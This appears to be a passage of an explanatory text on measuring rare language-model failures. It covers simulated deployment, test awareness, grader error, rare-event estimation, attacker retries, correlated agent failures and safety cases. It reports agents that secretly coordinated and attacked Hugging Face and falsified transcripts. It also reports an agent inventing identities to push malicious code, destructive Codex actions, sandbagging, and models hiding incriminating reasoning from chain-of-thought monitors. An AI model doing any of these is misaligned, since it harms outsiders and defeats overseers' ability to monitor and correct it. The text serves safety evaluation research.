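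They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. To make the results more realistic, the simulating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A language model judge then saw a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of them.

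A simulation that fools a judge could still produce the wrong failure rate, because the judge may overlook a detail that affects the agent's behaviour. Williams and colleagues also compared the rates directly. When they reran GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real records.

### Does the model notice that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which would make the measured rate misleading. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

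They also checked GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it thought it was being tested. The model mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in conventional tests for deception or cheating, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure of awareness, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

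Later results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, its most capable model at release, showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than an unrealistic simulation. Comparing Astra's simulated tasks with its own real ones would separate the two explanations. OpenAI considers the judge's ability to pick out the real version more informative, and the judge chose wrongly 42.6% of the time for Astra.

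### Using public conversations

OpenAI notes that companies usually can't share users' private conversations with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They ran each of three models on 100,000 of these conversations.

The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for deceptive behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

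An outside group could use this method to compare models from several companies. But WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others. OpenAI's researchers did the validation, and only people with access to the private records can repeat the comparison with real use.

### When the grader is wrong

All these rates depend on a grader that makes mistakes. In an earlier safety test of GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI traced a poor score on hate to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

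Let p be the true failure rate, a the share of failures that the grader catches, and e the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The share of all replies that it flags is

q = a × p + e × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁵ and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. Then q, the share of replies flagged, is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the true rate. A million replies would produce about 110 flags, 10 of them real failures. If the true rate doubled, q would rise by only about 9%.

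Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (q − e) / (a − e)

The correction works well when failures are common, but for rare ones it needs a very accurate value of e. To estimate e to within 10%, people would have to check about 4 million harmless replies, enough to find some 400 false alarms. Even then, the uncertainty in e would be 10⁻⁵, as large as the failure rate, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from zero to twice the true rate. e may also change with each new model, because a different style of writing can cause different grading errors.

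An easier solution is for people to read all 110 flagged replies and count the 10 real failures. This removes the false alarms without anyone having to know e, but it doesn't reveal the failures the grader missed. People would have to read 300,000 unflagged replies and find no failures to show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 is a failure. They could instead give the grader known failures to see how many it catches, but the failures people know about may be easier to spot.

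OpenAI's forecasts for some categories are so low that false alarms must be rare. The grader flagged extremism in only 0.8 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2, so the false-alarm rate, e, could hardly have been higher than that. Still, many of the flags could have been wrong. Comparing forecasts with real use cannot show how many were, because the same grader labels both. Even if most flags were false alarms, the forecast would look excellent as long as the false-alarm rate stayed steady.

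### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI included experimental estimates of this kind in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, it published forecasts for ChatGPT, including 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It also predicted about 40% more forbidden sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer violations in conversations about mental health. It reported changes as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories. With 20 categories, that threshold would produce two false findings on average if nothing had changed.

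OpenAI derived these changes by comparing simulations of both models, so an error in the environment that affects both equally cancels out. It also ran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations to measure how far the simulation was from reality. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deceptive behaviour. However, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much, so those forecasts are of little use as evidence.

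For Codex, OpenAI counts actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. The simulation predicted more of these actions from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside the company found an increase of similar size.

In September 2026, OpenAI forecast that Astra would take such actions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 54,218 simulated tasks, its monitor flagged them 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. If we treat the two counts as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. Leaving out tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested gives a reduction of 57%.

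The interval assumes that the monitor is equally accurate for both models. The monitor relies on a model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things there. If the monitor's catch rate for Astra's violations were only 47% of its catch rate for Sol's, the two models would have the same true rate of violations. The difference in catch rates may well be smaller than that, since OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions can be recognised without the chain of thought. But on their own, this monitor's flag counts cannot show how much of the improvement is real, even if they come from Astra's real use.

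## How are language-model failures too rare to observe estimated?

A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies will probably not appear when a company tests a chatbot by replaying a million saved conversations. But if the chatbot then answers a billion messages a day, it will produce about 100 such failures each day. Since 2024, researchers have adapted rare-event methods from engineering to estimate how often such failures occur from thousands of replies instead of billions.

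### Prompts, replies and repeated use

Whether a chatbot fails depends partly on which prompt a user sends and partly on luck, because the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and a harmful one the next. Let r(x) be the per-query failure probability, which is the chance that the model's reply to prompt x is a failure. The overall failure probability, p, is the average of r(x) over the operational profile, and the chance of at least one failure in n independent uses is

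1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Two chatbots with the same failure probability p can be dangerous in different ways. Suppose one always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while the other fails in one reply in a million whatever the prompt. Both have a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million uses. Anyone who knows a bad prompt for the first chatbot can get a harmful reply every time, but its developers can fix the fault if they find the prompt. The second will eventually give a harmful reply to any request repeated often enough, and it has no specific bad prompt for developers to find.

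### When only the prompt is random

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the problem of low-probability estimation. Given a model and a precise description of how prompts arise, the goal is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling.

The experiments used small models with one, two or four layers, and removed randomness from the replies by always taking the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Random prompts were built from eight recipes, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. A failure meant that the model produced one chosen token. To learn the true probabilities, the experiments ran 4.3 billion prompts for each recipe and model, and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ were then picked. Each estimation method was allowed only about 65,000 runs.

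Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for prompts that make the chosen token more likely. Two others extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The better of these two splits the activations from each random prompt into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, but it is valid only if the parts are independent, which isn't guaranteed by their being uncorrelated.

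Importance sampling was more accurate, but it depends on finding prompts that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding a prompt that gives a particular result is infeasible. The probability of that result is still easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random. Wu and Hilton therefore still see promise in methods that use activations.

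Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, correct the way Wu and Hilton scored the methods. If R is the true probability divided by the estimate, the original penalty was

R − ln R − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. An estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

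Parulekar and Liu's penalty stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets users choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduce a method, related to subset simulation, that moves activations step by step towards values that produce the chosen token. When both kinds of error counted about equally, this method beat recombining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the other model. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is safer, but it could lead a company to reject a model that is good enough.

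These experiments are still far from testing real misbehaviour. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could simply block it. The "true" probabilities are also uncertain at the lowest end, because only about four in 4.3 billion prompts would produce an output with probability 10⁻⁹.

### Failures concentrated in a few prompts

Kim and colleagues tested three models on school maths problems, whose answers a computer can check exactly. They varied the names and numbers in nine problem templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. The models' failures were concentrated in a few versions. In one template, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The cross-entropy method can learn to sample such versions more often.

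Majority voting makes the pattern sharper. The model answers each question several times, and its most common answer is used. This removes most occasional errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a model gets one question wrong 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer to another 60% of the time. With 15 answers per question, the error rate falls to about 1 in 30,000 on the first question but rises to 79% on the second.

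The method reduced the number of runs most for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on a single template. With 4 votes, the method needed about as many runs as ordinary sampling. With 8 it needed about a third as many, and with 16, 156 times fewer. For every other combination of model and template, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and often less than 3-fold. Kim and colleagues expect smaller gains for a model that answers only once, because its failures are more scattered.

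They also counted only results whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in 98 to 100 of 100 repetitions. A developer who doesn't know the true rate cannot make this check.

The paper's title refers to "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, which means 10 failures in a million queries. At 99.9% reliability there would be 100 times as many, though Kim and colleagues call the gap an order of magnitude. They report precise estimates mostly for failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so their results do not yet show that the method works at five nines.

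### Testing a model from the outside

Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's activations. The method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* requires only the model's replies. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten models whose weights are public.

The RARETRAP method uses subset simulation, which works by making small changes to a situation. Text is hard to change by a small amount, so the method starts with a short list of random numbers. A fixed formula turns the list into points in the space where another language model represents its tokens, and the token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt. Changing the numbers slightly then tends to leave much of the prompt the same.

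RARETRAP looks for extremely long or repetitive replies, which waste computing power. Length and repetition can increase gradually, so the method can work through milder cases towards the extreme ones. Many harmful replies would be harder to study this way unless a grader could score how close a harmless reply came to being harmful.

Eshra and colleagues could make an estimate from as few as 200 replies. However, they assembled their prompts from random points in a model's token space, and such prompts do not represent what people type. The estimates also changed substantially with the model that supplied the token space. They therefore offer the estimates as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

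### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and studied the replies. They gave five publicly available models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get round refusals. For every request, they first took each model's most predictable reply, then sampled 10,000 replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one predictable reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
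|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Many requests that seemed safe after one reply led to harmful replies when the model was sampled more times. Which model seems safer can also depend on the number of replies sampled. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more requests after over 1,000 replies per request.

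Grading errors could account for part of the increase. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful reply even with a safe model. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the false-alarm rate is no more than about 2 in 100,000, at least for that model's replies. False alarms at that rate could explain much of Olmo's result, but not the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

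### Sampling from a less safe version

Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a less safe version of the same model. They subtract the model's average activations on safe examples from its average activations on unsafe ones, then add the difference to its activations as it generates replies. This technique, called activation steering, makes harmful replies more common. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

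As in the traffic simulations, this weight is a product of many ratios, here one for each token, so it can vary enormously. To limit the variation, the researchers can have the steered model write only the beginning of a reply and the original model finish it, which makes all the later ratios 1. They can also blend the two models' probabilities for each token. They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

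The estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Estimating a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ took 500 replies. The same number of replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request and excluded requests for which none of these samples was harmful. It therefore cannot check estimates much below 10⁻⁴, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² estimated for Phi-4 on one request. Steering can also make one kind of harmful reply common while leaving another rare, so the steered sample may miss the rare kind. The method requires the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

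Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's failure probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst wording. An estimate for one wording therefore does not reliably predict how often the model will fail when other users word the same request differently.

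Random editing can replace a steered model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly cut a text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject it by a rule that favours unusual texts. They then reweight the texts to recover their true probabilities. They tested the method by searching for hard-to-read passages from a small model trained on children's stories, which does not show how well it would find harmful replies from a large model.

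### Forecasting the worst of a million prompts

Developers can test only a small sample of the prompts that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, extrapolates from the sampled prompts most likely to cause a failure.

Let Q(n) be the value that r(x) exceeds for one prompt in n, so Q(1,000) is roughly the largest failure probability among 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each r into a score,

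s = −ln(−ln r)

This spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. They assume that the share of prompts scoring above s eventually falls exponentially, as in the generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = 0:

share above s ≈ e^(−(s − μ)/β)

Setting the share equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

s = μ + β ln n

which is a straight line when plotted against ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. Converting back from s gives

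−ln Q(n) = e^(−μ) × n^(−β)

so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast assumes that it keeps shrinking by that factor:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast of the largest failure probability |
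|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 0.0004 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 0.003 |

The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test data. If the exponent for 1,000 prompts had been 6.5 instead of 6, the forecast for a million prompts would be about nine times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological information. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. To save computation, the researchers mostly used the tested model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce one fixed sentence containing the information, which required no sampling. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

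The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both statistics cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

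They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 uses, and these forecasts are typically off by a factor of 20. This chance can be high even when no prompt is especially dangerous. If every prompt has a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one failure in 500,000 uses is 99%.

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses other ways to give the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would have a failure probability above 0.5. Angell and colleagues' method could supply better estimates of r(x) for such forecasts. Angell and colleagues also made forecasts, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70%. The predictions were good, but both sets probably contained rewordings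 of the same requests, which makes the task easier than predicting entirely new requests.

Jones and colleagues argue that, on a logarithmic scale, reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation than their tests did. That seems optimistic, because their tests extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. The trend might change before then, and the method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

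### Lower bounds that can be proved

The estimates from all these methods could be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a lower bound on the failure probability for a given prompt.

One method searches a tree of possible replies, in which each step adds a token with a probability given by the model. Suppose the model starts a reply with a certain token with probability 0.01, follows it with a second with probability 0.2, and adds a third with probability 0.5, at which point the text is already harmful. That branch has probability 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. If the search finds a separate harmful branch with probability 0.0004, the failure probability is at least 0.0014, because a reply cannot follow both branches and their probabilities therefore add. Unexplored branches can only increase the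 total.

Nazeri and colleagues use the model's activations to guide the search towards harmful branches. A poor guide weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because the probabilities come from the original model. The proof assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues, and that the grader labels it correctly.

With ordinary sampling, the lower bound on the failure rate stays at zero until a failure appears. In one example, the samples contained no harmful replies at one randomness setting and four at a higher one.

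| Study | What is random | Access needed | Smallest probability checked | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Prompt | Model's internals | 10⁻⁹, for single tokens | Importance sampling is correct on average; the activation methods rely on approximations |
| Kim and colleagues | Prompt and reply | Replies | About 10⁻⁴ | Approximate confidence interval |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Replies | None for real traffic | Estimate for artificial prompts only |
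| Angell and colleagues | Reply | Weights | About 10⁻⁴ | Correct on average if the steered model can produce every harmful reply |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompt and reply | Token probabilities, or many replies per prompt | Worst of 90,000 prompts | None if the line bends |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Reply | Token probabilities and activations | Needs no check, because the bound is proved | Certain lower bound if the grader is right |

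A lower bound can refute a safety claim. If a company claims that the failure probability for a prompt is below 0.001, a proved lower bound of 0.0014 shows that the claim is false. Refuting a claim about overall use is harder. If one in every million prompts that users send is that prompt, the bound shows only that the overall failure probability is at least 1.4 × 10⁻⁹.

But a lower bound cannot show that a model is safe. The true probability could be 0.5 even when the bound is 10⁻⁹, because the search may have missed most of the harmful branches.

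To prove that the probability of a harmful reply is below 0.001, the researchers would need to find harmless replies that together account for more than 99.9% of the probability. They could stop following a branch once it turned harmful, but they would have to follow each harmless branch to its end, because a harmless opening can still lead to harm. If each of the 200 tokens in a reply has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and covering 99.9% would take more than a billion such replies. Random sampling needs far fewer replies. By the formula for a clean test, 3,000 replies without a failure give an upper bound of 0.001 for that prompt at 95% confidence.

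## What if an attacker chooses the inputs, or the system behaves differently under test?

A test of 3,000 replies with no unsafe ones supports an upper confidence bound of 0.001 on the rate of unsafe replies only if the replies are independent and come from the same source as real use. With language models, these assumptions can fail because an attacker chooses the inputs, copies of one model fail together, or the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

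### Attackers and the worst input

Ordinary users' prompts follow the operational profile, but an attacker looks for whichever prompt works. Let p be the average failure probability, P(i) the share of ordinary messages that consist of prompt i, and r(i) the chance that the model fails on it. Since p is at least P(i) × r(i),

r(i) ≤ p / P(i)

If p is 10⁻⁶, the model can fail at most once in 10,000 times on a prompt that makes up 1% of messages. For a prompt that ordinary users send once in a billion messages, the formula gives 1,000, which is no limit, so the model could fail on that prompt every time.

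An attacker without a special prompt can simply try again. By the earlier formula for repeated use, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, the chance of at least one success grows quickly:

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Companies can suspend the accounts of attackers who keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability r = 0.001 and the company catches a tenth of the unsuccessful tries, an attacker's chance of success before suspension is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 1%. But with 100 accounts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is back to 63%.

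Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each reply. Suppose a prompt works only if it has the right option for each of five features, with ten options per feature. Random guessing takes 100,000 tries on average. If refusals become less firm whenever one feature is right, the attacker can find the right options one feature at a time, in at most 50 tries. Subset simulation finds rare failures in much the same way. Angell and colleagues' rewordings showed how much wording alone can matter. Once someone publishes a working prompt, others can use it without searching.

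Developers can still collect statistics on attacks by treating each attacker as a random draw. If 30 independent teams each spend 40 hours trying to break a model and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed is about 10%. This result is weak evidence about how a team with a year to spend would do. It also gives little assurance against 1,000 teams, since only one has to succeed.

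In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) classify deliberate, malicious harm as a matter of security rather than safety, but want engineers to consider safety and security together. The two are hard to separate for a public chatbot because an accident or an attack can produce the same reply.

### Copies that fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail every day. If they all share a fault that some event triggers on one day in 1,000, all 10,000 fail on that day and none fail on the others. The average rate is the same, but three days without a failure are much weaker evidence of safety when the fault is shared. If the agents are independent, those days count as 30,000 clean trials and give an upper bound of 0.0001 on each agent's daily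 failure rate. If they share the fault, the same days count as only three trials, and there is a 99.7% chance that all three would be clean.

If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures, n copies give as precise an estimate of the failure rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 copies are worth about 99. Adding more hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, or 100.

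Copies can also influence each other. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, intending each to work alone. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat.

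Seven hundred out of tens of thousands is a few per cent at most, but the share in the next batch could be very different, because most of the agents joined through a message board that one agent had set up. The number might have been close to zero without that agent, or much higher with an earlier start.

Testing agents one at a time can miss failures that spread between them. In a simple model of contagion, each failing agent leads R others to fail on average. If R is below 1, one initial failure produces an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, or ten when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or above, the failures can spread through the whole group. Testing an agent alone provides no information about R because there are no other agents for it to influence.

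The records of such an incident may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### When the model recognises a test

Suppose a model recognises a share a of tests and never misbehaves in those, but fails with probability u whenever it takes the situation to be real. Then

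p_test = (1 − a) × u

If a is 0.99, a test of 3,000 tasks contains only about 30 that the model takes to be real. A clean result then gives an upper bound on u of about 0.1, instead of the 0.001 it would give if the model took all 3,000 to be real. If a is 0.999, the model takes only about three tasks to be real, and the bound rises to about 0.63. If the model recognises every test, clean results provide no evidence about u, however many there are.

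A model may behave differently under test because its training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that look like tests, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

The engineers don't know *a* either. They can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, as OpenAI did for its simulated conversations, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Making the tests more realistic lowers *a*, which helps more than adding tests of the old kind.

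Another option is to begin with limited real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. The old tests may have missed them because the tests were too short or too simple, rather than because the model recognised that it was being tested. Evidence from real use avoids both problems, provided that the first users resemble later ones and that somebody can limit the harm in the meantime.

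### Ten runs out of 122

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a rare count of serious misbehaviour by AI agents in its *Incident Report*. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Agents from seven models had been working on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

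The share is 8.2%. The exact 95% interval adds a lower limit to the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, with a 2.5% error on each side:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

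The overall figure depends on the mix of models, so it would probably have been higher if the test had included more runs of Mythos 5.

The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions but traced most of them to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In the extreme case where one agent's actions set off all the others, the 122 runs would contain one independent event. The interval for the rate of such events would be 0.02% to 4.5%, and an unknown number of failures would follow each one.

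Even a perfect interval around the 8.2% rate would not show how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, because the test conditions were different. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Multiplying 8.2% by the share of attacks that the filters would let through would correct only for the filters, not for other differences such as the tasks that customers set.

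AISI also examined this evaluation because it had triggered an alarm. If it was the worst of many evaluations, the rate across all of them is lower than the rate in this one. AISI is auditing its earlier tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

It is unclear whether test awareness raised or lowered the count. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. An agent that thinks its victims are invented may do things it would otherwise avoid, and the test would then overstate the danger in real use. The count does show that these models can behave this way without anyone asking them to, though a single confirmed case would have been enough to show that.

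### Catastrophes without precedent

There are no events from which to estimate the rate of the worst outcomes, such as an AI system helping to cause a mass-casualty attack. Four years without such an event give a 95% upper bound of 3/4, or 0.75 events per year, which is too high to be reassuring. The next model will also be more capable than the ones in use during those years, so the bound may not apply to it.

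Developers can instead argue that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If it cannot help design a pathogen, it doesn't matter how often it tries or who asks. This argument depends on testers drawing out everything the model can do, which is why AISI removes the filters. If they find no dangerous ability, they may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. Testing one copy of a model may also understate what many copies can do together, since the agents METR studied reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

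The argument no longer holds once a model has the ability. OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", is for capabilities that could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, so no historical record of that harm can exist.

Experts can then estimate the probability of each step towards the harm, given the steps before it, and multiply the estimates. For example, three steps estimated at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 give 10⁻⁵. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 50 (10 to the power √3). If the experts are all too optimistic for the same reason, the product could be too low by a factor of 1,000.

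A safety case can combine these arguments with test results and engineering safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to use a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Kaas and Habli add that such arguments are informal, so even a well-supported conclusion can be false. A safety case needs to allow for that possibility.

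### How one doubtful step limits the argument

Suppose a safety case concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is at most x, but there is a chance δ that one of its steps is wrong. If the probability would then be h, the overall figure is

P(catastrophe) ≤ x + δ × h

With x = 10⁻⁶, δ = 1% and h = 10%, the bound is about 0.001. Nearly all of it comes from the doubtful step. More evidence for the other steps would barely lower the bound, because it would only reduce x.

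OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists its three main parts: alignment training (which teaches the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. The guidelines do not cover deployment, which would need its own safety case because *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to a given context.

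Suppose, for illustration, that in one training run there is a 10% chance that the model tries to break out, a 10% chance that containment then fails, and a 10% chance that monitoring also misses it. The chance of all three is 0.1%. Now add a 1% chance that training produces a model that will try to break out and can defeat both containment and monitoring. The total rises to about 1.1%. Making ordinary containment failures ten times rarer would lower it only to about 1.0%, so the developers would need to find evidence about the 1% chance.

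Several of the guidelines address such shared weaknesses. Tamper-proof records would stop agents from altering the evidence that monitors and investigators rely on. The Indian Express also reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Vetoes help if one reviewer spots a flaw the others miss, but reviewers who all read the same document may well overlook the same flaw.

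By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. The company had also cut frontier training off from the live internet and was using teams of its strongest models to attack the containment. These attacks are a good test against existing models, but the next model may be better at escaping. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted whether the September proposal would be enough, but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

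### Whether to put a number on it

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. People who want numerical estimates can accept this and still object to a purely verbal case, since "very unlikely" could mean 1 in 100 to one reviewer and 1 in a million to another. According to Kaas and Habli, setting the threshold for "safe enough" is a value judgement, and whether the system meets it is a factual question. It is harder to separate the judgement from the factual question without a number.

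Critics say such numbers are falsely precise because a figure like 10⁻⁵ looks like a measurement even when every factor in it is a guess. The reactor shutdown dispute supports their objection, since the specialists' estimates differed by a factor of 400 billion.

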